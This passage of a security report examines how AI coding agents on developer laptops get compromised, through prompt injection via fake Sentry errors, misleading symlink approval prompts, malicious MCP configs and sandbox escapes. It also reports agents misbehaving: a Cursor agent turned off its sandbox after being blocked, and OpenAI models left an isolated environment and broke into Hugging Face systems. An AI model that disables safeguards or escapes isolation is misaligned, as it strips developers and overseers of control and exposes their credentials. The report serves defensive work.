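
The microVM worked as designed, and the agent never had to read the key. The proxy was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used the developer's authority at an address that the kit's author chose. Storing all the keys in one place means that a single error in the proxy can expose any of them.

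Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy check the destination against the domains the developer approved, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens. If the developer approved a credential but no destination for it, Docker treats the credential as unapproved. PCQuest advises users to upgrade, review their kits and replace any keys that may have leaked. Because the log doesn't show which requests carried a key, developers who ran third-party kits on an affected version should replace those keys even if the log looks normal.

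### Darktrace and the model provider's key

Nearly every agent that uses a hosted model needs a key to the model's provider, and that key may give access to more than the model. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a lab test that the security company Darktrace reported in November 2026. A standard Anthropic API key also gives access to file storage and to memory stores, which are collections of text files that help agents remember things between sessions.

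In Darktrace's scenario, the attacker has already compromised a developer's machine and found such a key there. The researchers used a memory store to pass instructions to Claude Code on the machine and collect its results. They then used Anthropic's file storage to copy a 1 GB file out of a simulated company network. All the traffic went to the address Claude Code normally uses to contact its model, so a list of allowed domains would not have stopped it. Darktrace says it used no vulnerability in Anthropic's platform and has not seen real attackers use the technique.

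The remedy is to give the agent a narrower credential. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's Chief AI Officer, says that OAuth credentials do not reach the memory stores, and recommends OAuth or a company login system wherever the provider supports it. If a company has to use an API key, he advises making it short-lived and narrow, keeping it out of places such as shell history and environment variables, and protecting it as seriously as a production credential. He also suggests monitoring the agent for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden change in how much data it exchanges with its provider.

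A credential proxy would probably have broken this channel, because the attacker needs a copy of the key outside the developer's machine to leave instructions and collect the results. But if the proxy adds the key to every request to Anthropic's domain, hostile code in the sandbox could still write to a memory store that other agents read. To prevent this, the company needs a credential without access to memory stores, or a proxy rule that allows requests to the model but blocks requests to storage.

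## Do approvals protect the laptop?

Approvals protect the laptop only if the developer sees an accurate prompt and examines it before anything dangerous runs. They can fail if the prompt misdescribes the action, the developer approves without checking, or code runs without a prompt. Security researchers demonstrated all three failures on widely used agents in 2026. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for agents and so benefit from alarming results, but fixes by the agent vendors confirm many of the findings.

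### Prompts that name the wrong file

*GhostApproval*, a study released in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, tested six agents with an old symbolic-link trick. The researchers made a repository with a file that looked like a settings file but was a link to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder, such as the list of SSH keys that can log in to her machine. The README contained an instruction to add a line to the settings file. An agent that complied added the attacker's key to the real list, which let the attacker log in without a password.

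| Agent | What the developer saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | Report rejected, but newer versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A proposed edit naming the link | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |
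| Augment | Nothing | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |

Only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked permission before writing. Windsurf showed buttons that looked like a request for permission, but they could only undo a change it had already made, and an attacker might have used the new key by then. Augment also read a file of fake cloud credentials through a link and displayed the contents in its chat.

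Claude Code's approval prompt showed only a request to edit `project_settings.json`, although the agent had already identified the target in its reasoning as a configuration file for the command shell.

Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument. If trusting a folder covered every later edit, Claude Code would not need an approval prompt for each one. The prompt is there so that the developer can judge the edit, and she can't do that if the prompt names the wrong file.

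The companies also disagree about when the warning was added. Anthropic told Wiz in July that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the original warning apparently did not cover the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards check where a link leads and warn before writing to sensitive files.

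Google, Amazon and Cursor each took between 12 and 14 weeks to release a fix. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Google owns Wiz. Wiz still rated the flaw in Google's product as critical. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaws. The remedy is ordinary programming that finds the real target, shows it to the developer, and writes nothing until she answers.

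Web pages can mislead a developer in a similar way. Many agents now have a built-in browser for previewing an application or reading documentation. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes tests by Forever Security, which published flaws in five of these browsers in October 2026. In GitHub Copilot, a hostile page could report a false address, so the address bar showed the URL of GitHub's login page above a counterfeit form. The agent's list of tabs repeated the false address, so asking the agent to check would not have helped. GitHub fixed this on 13 October, before Forever reported it.

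In Cursor, a page showed a harmless-looking "Start setup" button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve it by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not always work, and its success depended on the model. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

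### Accurate prompts for hostile commands

An approval prompt can describe a command correctly and still give the developer little reason to refuse it. Tenet Security, which sells security for agents, demonstrated this with an attack it calls "agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. An application identifies itself to Sentry with a key that website owners deliberately publish in their pages' code, so anyone can use the key to submit a fake error.

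Tenet's fake errors included a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, that recommended running a diagnostic package. When a developer asked her agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the package with her permissions. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that the agent cannot verify whether an error came from a real crash or an attacker. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) attribute the general problem to coding assistants' reliance on unvetted outside material.

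Tenet reports that the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with public keys that accepted fake errors. These are only possible targets, since an attack works only if the organisation also connects Sentry to an agent that can run commands.

Accounts of the confirmed cases differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* refers to more than 100 real-world targets. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes agents at more than 100 organisations running Tenet's harmless test code. Tenet Security wrote on 9 June that more than 100 agents acted on the fake errors in controlled testing, with confirmed cases at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. The number of organisations is therefore uncertain, but the attack worked outside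 Tenet's own machines.

Tenet's attack required nothing from the developer beyond her usual request to investigate errors. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures how often agents followed the planted advice, not how often people would have approved the command. But an approval prompt might not have helped much, because it would have accurately shown a command to run a diagnostic package, apparently on Sentry's recommendation. To refuse, the developer would have to suspect the error report, and she had probably asked the agent to read it to avoid reading it herself.

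The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop them either. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called a fix at the root "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string in Tenet's test. Tenet released a free tool that makes Cursor and Claude Code more resistant to instructions in untrusted data.

Tenet argues that conventional security products miss the attack because every step is authorised. That may be true of products that look for unauthorised behaviour, but a sandbox that blocks connections to unknown addresses would stop the package from sending out stolen keys, even if someone had authorised the command that started it.

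### How often reviewers miss something dangerous

Approval rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives Anthropic's earlier approval rate as about 93 per cent of requests, slightly below the 97 per cent that Anthropic reported later. Tests that include dangerous actions are more useful. The table gives each published result as the share of bad actions that the reviewer failed to stop.

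| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | One dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | 86.4% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex's auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
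| Codex's auto-review | Prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | 0.7% |

Only the first two rows compare reviewers on the same commands. In those rows, the model did far better than the people, even allowing for the artificial setting. The comparison also favours the model because the company that makes it designed the test. But the gap is large enough that a developer who switches from manual approval to auto mode is probably better protected against obviously dangerous commands.

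The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine missed actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. But the test used real cases, so it is a better guide to everyday accidents than the synthetic tests.

Even a classifier with a low miss rate offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If it misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts gets through about 30 per cent of the time. The attempts may not be independent, however, since a classifier that detects an attack once may detect it again. Claude Code limits the risk by returning to asking the developer after three blocks in a row, but human reviewers did worse than the classifier in the test. An attacker also has to overcome the model's own resistance before the agent proposes a dangerous command.

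These classifiers' errors now affect many more people. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators get an email before the default changes for their organisations.

### Trust prompts that a developer has to accept

A developer usually has to trust a project's folder before an agent can work in it. *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (Help Net Security, May 2026) describes how Adversa AI, a security company, examined this step in four command-line agents. In the attack, a malicious repository includes a configuration file that defines an MCP server and a setting that approves it automatically. Once the developer trusts the folder, the agent starts the server as an ordinary program with her permissions.

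All four agents made trust the default answer, so pressing Enter was enough. Their warnings varied:

- Gemini CLI listed the servers by name.
- Cursor's command-line version mentioned MCP in general terms.
- GitHub's Copilot CLI did not mention it.
- Claude Code asked whether the developer had created the project or trusted it.

An older version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic removed the warning and the option. This made the prompt shorter but took away the best choice for a developer who wanted to use the agent on code she had not yet checked.

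Forever Security's study shows how broadly a vendor may interpret this one decision. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page stored in a project and opened in the built-in browser could read files anywhere on the disk and send them out. Codex did not limit such pages to the project. VS Code and Claude Desktop did, but they checked only the page itself, not the background scripts it started. In the demonstration, the agent supplied a link to the page while setting up a project. One click by the developer was enough for the page to collect SSH keys, `.env` files and registry tokens from the test machine.

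Microsoft declined to treat this as a flaw because Workspace Trust already protects the boundary. Anthropic also declined Forever's report of 23 July, but accepted an equivalent report that Noma Security sent a day later. OpenAI did not answer Forever, but according to KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), a German account of the research, it told The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on a solution. Neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix on 29 October, and it was unclear whether Anthropic had fixed Claude Desktop.

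Microsoft's position has some logic, because a trusted project can already run tasks with the developer's full permissions, so a page that reads her files gives an attacker little extra. But VS Code tried to confine local pages to the project folder, which would be pointless if trusting the folder were meant to give them access to the whole disk. A developer may also reasonably expect opening a report in a browser to be safer than running a program.

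VS Code's trust prompt protects a developer who keeps a suspicious project in Restricted Mode. But VS Code disables agents until she trusts the folder, so she cannot use an agent on the project without also trusting its code. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, told Help Net Security that everyone accepts the prompt because an agent is unusable without it, and that in practice "that prompt provides zero protection to the user". Forever did not measure how many people accept, so "everyone" and "zero" are too strong, but his complaint is fair for anyone who wants an agent's help with a suspicious project.

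### Code that runs without a prompt

Once the developer trusts a folder, the project may be able to run code before she asks the agent to do anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found ways to do this in both Codex and Claude Code. These methods didn't require a response from the model or an approved command.

Codex asks the developer to review a project's hooks separately, and asks again if a hook's definition changes. Datadog's researchers therefore used an MCP server, which Codex started without a separate review. Even the hook review covers only a hook's definition, not the contents of any script the hook runs.

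When Claude Code starts, it runs Git to collect information about the repository. The researchers used a project setting that controls where the machine looks for programs to make Claude Code run a program from the repository instead. That program did the attacker's work and then called the real Git so that nothing seemed wrong. Blocking that one setting would not solve the problem because, as Datadog Security Labs points out, other programs can interpret their own settings as code to run.

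Attackers already use similar methods. Datadog cites three malicious npm packages that added hooks to Claude Code, and those hooks ran every time a developer reopened the affected project. In the bug-fix example, the developer trusted her company's folder long ago, so a package installed for one fix could add a hook there that runs in later sessions without prompting her to trust the folder again.

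During installation, the malicious script in the Nx packages of August 2025 bypassed the developer's approval settings by turning off permission prompts when it started the agents it found. Even if she used her agent only in Manual mode, that setting applied only to sessions she started herself. The script ran under her account, so it could start another session with different settings. An agent that asked before every action would therefore have protected her only if she had refused the original installation.

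GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets does not show how many the agents found. Administrators can prohibit modes that skip approval prompts, which would make this use of an agent harder. The script could still search the developer's files itself, so only an operating-system limit or keeping her keys off the machine would have protected the keys.

On a build server, there may be nobody to approve the agent's actions. Adversa found that Claude Code showed no trust dialog when it ran through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, because that environment has no terminal. If the company's pipeline runs the agent on an outsider's pull request, files in that request can start a program that has access to the server's credentials. Adversa published a working demonstration that sent out the server's environment variables. An attacker could steal a deployment key this way even if the company had carefully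 approved every action on its laptops.

### What an approval can do

Supporters of approvals can fairly answer that these studies focus on attacks, while much of the value of approval prompts is in preventing accidents. A developer who sees a command before it runs can catch a misunderstanding like the one over the shared branches, and Claude Code's users often reject its plans.

The products have also improved. Several vendors have fixed the misleading prompts that Wiz found, Codex has added a separate review for hooks, and VS Code opens new folders in Restricted Mode. In Trajectory Labs' tests, the latest Claude models rarely followed planted instructions, even without the classifier. Tenet's attacks succeeded 85 per cent of the time, but Tenet used different attacks and tested several agents two months earlier. Attacks on the latest models may therefore succeed much less often than Tenet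 found, although a new style of attack could raise the rate again.

A malicious package can run code that never reaches the agent's permission system. Approvals can't stop that code, even if vendors correct prompts that name the wrong file, a model reviews commands without getting tired, or the developer reads more carefully. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

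For the developer with the bug report, approvals are worth keeping for decisions about purpose, such as whether to change the company's code in a certain way or delete someone's work. They are too unreliable to be the only protection for the keys on her laptop. If the agent will install a stranger's package, those keys should be out of its reach before the approval prompt appears, so that a mistaken approval does not expose them.

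## Does the boundary hold in both directions?

To keep a mistaken approval from exposing the developer's keys, a boundary must confine the agent's code no matter what she approves. It must stop hostile code from breaking out while it runs. It must also protect against hostile code that stays inside but changes a project file that a trusted program on the laptop later runs. The evidence from 2026 suggests that these changed files are the bigger problem for coding agents.

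### What has to fail for code to get out

Command sandboxes such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap share the laptop's kernel, as ordinary containers do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents on Kubernetes clusters, warns that one kernel flaw is enough to escape from a container, and NVIDIA's red team identifies the same risk in command sandboxes.

Escaping from a virtual machine normally requires a further flaw, this one in the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine. Prasakis notes that Amazon uses Firecracker microVMs for its Lambda and Fargate services, and that E2B and Vercel use microVMs for the agent sandboxes they sell. Virtualisation slows execution somewhat, but NVIDIA's red team considers the slowdown often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

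Attackers don't always need a flaw, because a badly chosen setting can give them a way out:

| Boundary | Flaw needed to reach the host | Setting that can make a flaw unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt or bubblewrap | One in the host's kernel | Permission to write to a startup file |
| Container | One in the host's kernel or the container software | Access to Docker's control socket |
| gVisor | One in gVisor, and usually another in the host's kernel | A writable mount of a sensitive folder |
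| Virtual machine on the laptop | One in the virtual machine monitor | A writable mount of the laptop's disk |
| Remote virtual machine | One in the virtual machine monitor, leading to the provider's host | A credential or network route into the company |

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes a July 2026 case in which researchers took control of a desktop agent's virtual machine, then reached the rest of the Mac through a writable mount of its disk, without needing the virtual machine monitor to fail. According to Techzine, the researchers estimated that about half a million Mac users were potentially vulnerable before Anthropic's update. The remedy is to mount only the folder the task needs. Anthropic says that only shell commands and the code Claude writes run in Cowork's virtual machine, while the agent's own file tools and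 local MCP servers run directly on the computer.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could escape containers where the researchers had planted known weaknesses. GPT-5 succeeded in half of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, later solved every task at least once, with a budget forty times as large. These results don't show that a model can escape a fully patched and carefully configured container, and the test did not cover escapes from virtual machines. But the models also found four escape routes the researchers had not intended, so even specialists can easily leave an opening.

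Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

### Permitted services are part of the boundary

A sandbox often has to contact outside services, some of which have more power than the sandbox does. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) found that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's control socket from their sandboxes. The boundary then depended on which requests Docker accepted.

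Network services create the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models left an isolated evaluation environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment had no direct internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access is not enough if a program can reach the internet indirectly by exploiting shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links.

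The report's "Plan of Action" announces several changes to OpenAI's research systems:

- High-risk or untrusted model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the sandboxes can still contact.
- Technical controls should stop a program or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
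- OpenAI's own models will regularly search the software, services and configuration for weaknesses.

OpenAI is also adding monitoring that reads its models' reasoning and alerts staff who can stop an experiment. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

These measures are for a laboratory that deliberately tests models' ability to attack computers, often without the safeguards in its public products. A company that uses agents to fix bugs may not need all of these measures. But it should assume that anything in the sandbox may attack an internal package mirror or log server that the sandbox can reach. Such a service should get prompt security updates and only the internet access it needs. A second network limit outside the sandbox is also useful, because a compromised sandbox can't simply turn it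 off.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its own test incidents involved environments wrongly believed to be offline, so a company has to verify isolation. Codex makes this fairly easy, since OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox to see what the sandbox blocks. If Anthropic's sandbox runtime starts without its settings file, it fails safe by blocking the network and nearly all writes, but Anthropic warns that a successful start does not prove that the user's settings loaded.

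### Files that trusted programs open later

Suppose the sandbox in the bug-fix example has no flaws. The malicious package can't read the developer's keys or contact its author, but it can edit the project because the sandbox has to let the agent do so. It changes a file that her editor uses to start a helper program. When she opens the project to look at the fix, the editor runs the attacker's command under her account, outside the sandbox.

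Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security found failures of this kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The agent wrote files that more trusted programs on the laptop later ran or relied on, so it rarely had to break its sandbox. Editors make this easy because they do so much automatically. A Python extension looks for a copy of Python to run, a Git extension scans repositories, and the editor loads a project's tasks.

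Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws that Pillar's researchers found in their products. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but gave them lower priority because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. Pillar sells software that watches for trusted programs running what an agent wrote, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but the vendors' fixes support its findings.

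The researchers want vendors to treat any project setting that can start a program as sensitive and to require explicit approval when an agent changes one. They also recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible. That would solve the problem in the example above, because the editor's helper would have no more access to her keys than the package did.

They also want tools to record whether a user, the repository or an agent created each file. An editor could then run a task the developer wrote and flag one that appeared during an agent's session. Without such a record, the editor cannot reliably tell them apart.

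### Protected paths and their gaps

Codex and Anthropic's sandbox runtime both make some files read-only even though the agent can write to the rest of the project.

In its default sandbox, Codex protects the whole `.git` folder, where Git keeps a repository's history, settings and hooks (scripts that run at set moments, such as before a commit). Codex also protects the `.codex` and `.agents` folders if they already exist. These can hold agent instructions and settings. Protecting all of `.git` is simple and strict, but it prevents sandboxed commands from making ordinary commits, because Git writes each commit to that folder.

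Anthropic's runtime protects less of the Git folder. It blocks changes to `.git/hooks`, and to `.git/config` unless the user allows them, which leaves the agent free to commit. At the top level of the project, it also blocks changes to:

- `.mcp.json`, which can define MCP servers
- `.claude/commands` and `.claude/agents`
- shell startup files

On macOS, the runtime checks these rules whenever a program tries to write, so they also cover repositories created during the session. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch. That list reliably covers the top of the project and includes nested copies found in a limited search, but it doesn't cover anything created later in the session. If the agent clones a library into the project to investigate the bug, hostile code could add a hook to the clone. The hook would run outside the sandbox if the developer later used Git there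 from her own terminal.

Claude Code's built-in Linux sandbox had a related flaw. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* records that versions before 2.1.2 did not protect the project's main settings file if it was missing at startup. Hostile code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run with the host's privileges when the developer restarted Claude Code. Anthropic fixed it, but a protection list built at launch can easily miss files that don't exist yet.

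The runtime lets Claude Code write to its own settings folder, so Anthropic tells users to block writes to any other paths in that folder from which Claude Code loads settings. Otherwise, a session could add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic also advises developers to review every writable path after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created.

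NVIDIA's red team says an agent should not be able to change any of its configuration files, even with approval. This is a reasonable rule for hooks and MCP settings, which rarely need to change during a bug fix. It can't cover the project's tests and build scripts, because changing them is often part of the job. If the developer runs the changed tests in her own terminal, they run with her authority, so she should run them in a sandbox until she has reviewed them.

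Transferring the work through Git instead of sharing a folder removes some of these risks. When a developer fetches the agent's commits, Git does not copy the hooks in the agent's `.git` folder. But the settings for the coding agent's own hooks may be in an ordinary project file, which Git transfers with the commits. NVIDIA warns that a malicious setting of this kind can affect everyone who clones the repository.

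### Build servers that run unreviewed code

A build server may start testing a branch as soon as the agent pushes it, before anyone has read the changes. If the build has access to a deployment key, the malicious package from the bug-fix example can steal it there, even though the key was never in the agent's sandbox.

A repository proxy does not prevent this. It can limit the agent to one branch, but pushing that branch may be enough to start a build. Some build services withhold secrets when an outsider proposes a change from a fork. But an agent that works for a developer often pushes to the company's own repository, where the service may treat the agent's branch like a colleague's.

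The company can divide the work between two builds. The first tests unreviewed branches in a disposable environment with no valuable secrets and limited network access. The second has the keys for publishing or deployment and runs only after someone has approved the change. The agent must not be able to give an unreviewed branch those keys by editing a build definition.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a build server at least gives the company a place to record what happens. On a laptop, an agent can write a file and a more powerful program can open it moments later, without any network traffic for a monitoring system to detect.

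### Editors connected to remote machines

Running the agent on a remote machine keeps its files off the laptop, but developers often want to open those files in their usual editor, as VS Code's Remote-SSH extension allows. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote* tells users to connect only to machines they trust, because a compromised remote machine "could use the VS Code Remote connection to execute code on your local machine".

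A company that assumes the agent's machine may be hostile can't follow Microsoft's advice if its developers connect to that machine with Remote-SSH.

*VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas* explains that the editor's SSH extension installs a program on the remote machine, and this program keeps a live connection to the editor on the laptop. In *Vibe Hacking*, the security firm Calif describes a security test in which it compromised a server that was supposed to be completely isolated, then found a route into the tested company's internal network because a developer was using Cursor to work on the server. With the editor's default settings, a malicious extension on the server could run commands on the developer's laptop.

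Calif believes that many developers treat a remote machine as a complete sandbox for AI agents. It recommends that the editor ask for approval before a remote extension opens a terminal on the laptop or types into one. Calif reports that Microsoft has suggested it will not change the extension to provide the isolation developers expect. Until the editor has stronger limits, a developer can review an untrusted machine's work through Git or a web page instead of connecting her main editor to it.

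The connection can also give the agent access to the developer's credentials. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes a developer's experiment with an agent that ran continuously on a small home computer. He had given the agent a GitHub token for one repository and turned off SSH key forwarding. When he asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository, it failed. After he connected to the computer with VS Code, the same request succeeded, because the editor had made his GitHub login available to other programs running under his account there.

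He calls this a temporary increase in the agent's privileges. Nobody had approved it, and the agent's settings hadn't changed. The login came through his use of GitHub Copilot, so the most direct fix was to sign out of Copilot on the agent's machine. He also suggests keeping long-running agents off the machine used for development.

### Promotion through Terok's Git gateway

At some point, the company has to bring the agent's work back into a trusted context. Promotion means doing this only after a check. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe an open-source system with a separate stage for it. They treat the agent, any instructions planted in its reading and the code it writes as untrusted. Terok has four safeguards:

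- **An isolated environment.** Each task runs in its own container, where the agent can act without approval prompts. An experimental option uses a microVM instead.
- **An egress firewall.** It blocks outside connections by default and lets the user approve particular destinations for each task.
- **A credential vault.** It keeps keys outside the container and adds them to requests through a proxy.
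- **A Git gateway.** It keeps the agent's commits in a separate repository until the user forwards them.

In the bug-fix example, Terok creates a gateway repository on the developer's laptop and fills it from the company's main repository, using a credential that the agent never receives. Terok then starts the container, where the agent sees the gateway as its usual remote repository.

The agent can now create branches, commit changes and push them without asking, but its pushes go only as far as the gateway, which Vyskočil and colleagues describe as a quarantine. A mistaken or hostile push therefore can't damage the main repository. It also doesn't start the company's build server in the usual way, because the server monitors the main repository.

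When the agent finishes, its work stays in the gateway until the developer examines it and chooses which commits or files to forward to the main repository. She also controls when newer code from the main repository enters the gateway, and the agent cannot see branches that she leaves out.

The gateway controls when code moves, but it can't determine whether the code is safe. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that the review is a nontrivial burden on the user, especially if an agent tries to hide something, but they see an advantage in checking the finished result instead of every command and small commit. The developer still needs to inspect the result safely, for example as plain text or in Restricted Mode, and to run any tests in another sandbox. If she opens the whole project in a trusted editor and runs its tests there, she has effectively promoted it before finishing the review.

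The system's threat model also excludes escapes from the container or microVM, so the quarantine does not help if hostile code reaches the host. By default, the container shares the host's kernel. The microVM option would protect better against an untrusted package, but it still lacks some features. The gateway doesn't yet carry pull requests and issues, so developers have to handle those separately.

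### What review costs

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had written for popular GitHub repositories. They searched for security terms, checked the matches by hand and found 1,293 pull requests that dealt with security. They then compared the ones that had closed with the agents' other closed pull requests:

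| | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until closed | 3.92 hours | 0.11 hours |
| Average number of comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |

These times run from when a pull request was opened to when it was closed, so they include waiting as well as any reading. The median of 0.11 hours, or about seven minutes, looks too short for careful review of many changes. But about two thirds of the pull requests in the study came from Codex, and a developer may inspect Codex's work before opening a pull request. The low median therefore doesn't prove that nobody reads agents' work, but it is a reason to check how a company reviews it.

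Much of the difference in merge rates comes from size. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the pull requests by the length of their descriptions, the only measure of size available for all of them. Among those with short and medium descriptions, reviewers merged security changes about as often as other changes. Among those with the longest descriptions, they merged 53.4 per cent of security changes and 60.2 per cent of the others. Security changes in this group took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for the others.

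People's security changes in the same repositories took a median of seven hours to close, longer than the agents' changes, but reviewers merged 79.2 per cent of them. Reviewers therefore read and rejected more of the agents' security work, so companies pay for some reviews that produce no usable change. *VeeReview* (2026) cites another analysis of the same collection of pull requests, which found that 46.41 per cent of agents' proposed fixes were rejected.

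The study measured how reviewers handled changes that were openly about security. It did not test whether they could find a flaw an agent had hidden in an ordinary change. Hidden flaws are the harder problem for Terok's gateway, because a malicious change may look like routine maintenance and attract no extra attention.

The size results also complicate Terok's case for reviewing larger steps. Checking one finished result saves the developer from reading abandoned attempts, but a large result takes longer to judge. She can reduce both problems by giving each agent a small task with its own gateway and reviewing the result once at the end. For the bug fix, she might accept the corrected function and its test in one review, and require a separate review for the new package, any change to the build and any file that can start a program.

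## Will developers work inside the limits?

A sandbox or a quarantine for code protects only the developers who use it. There is little evidence on how many do, and much of it comes from companies describing their own products. It suggests that a tool's default settings matter more than advice, as long as developers can still do ordinary work under them.

### How many developers use a sandbox

While designing SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. He asked those 68 whether they had used an isolated environment for their agents:

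| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and still use one | 26 | 38.2% |
| Yes, but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis recruited an informal convenience sample through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third of the agent users worked in security. He thinks use among developers in general is probably much lower than 38.2 per cent.

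Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 (60 per cent) had never considered it and 11 did not know of a good option. Nine (25.7 per cent) thought the security benefit was not worth the effort, and four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Respondents could give more than one reason. Six of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox said the benefit was not worth the effort.

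Another seven of the 35 considered their agent's built-in sandboxing sufficient, so some people counted as non-users may have a sandbox. Adding all seven would raise current use to 49 per cent. But 59 of the 68 agent users ran Claude Code, whose shell sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have less protection than they think.

Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports usage data from Cursor in which a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. That is close to Prasakis's result, but it is a share of requests, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

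### What gets in the way

Prasakis also asked the 33 current and former sandbox users what they had found difficult:

- setting up their files, tools and logins from scratch (8 people)
- getting ports and networking to work (8)
- sharing files between the sandbox and the laptop (7)
- managing several sandboxes (5)
- installing the sandbox (5)
- slowness (4)
- crashes (3)
- a mismatch between operating systems (3)
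- missing tools (2)

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Only four people complained about speed, so a faster virtual machine would remove few of the reported difficulties.

He wrote 23 tests based on the three most common kinds of difficulty and ran them on five microVM sandboxes for the Mac. One test checked whether a developer could open a port while the sandbox was running, and another checked whether installed packages survived a restart. A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, even an awkward one.

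| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, each | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built SideKernel and ran the tests. He fixed the pass criteria beforehand to reduce bias, but he also chose the tests. Each test has equal weight, so pasting an image into Claude counts as much as restricting the sandbox to chosen internet addresses. SideKernel can do only the first, and Docker Sandboxes only the second. A company worried about stolen code would care more about restricting internet access.

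The gap between the top two products and the others matters less because Microsandbox and SmolVM mainly serve agents that run inside other programs. A sixth product, VibeBox, would not run on either of the tester's two Macs. None of the tests measured security.

### What isolation costs in time and memory

gVisor's cost depends heavily on the work. Anthropic estimates almost no slowdown for pure computation, about a twofold slowdown for simple system calls, and a slowdown of up to 10 to 200 times for work that constantly opens and closes files.

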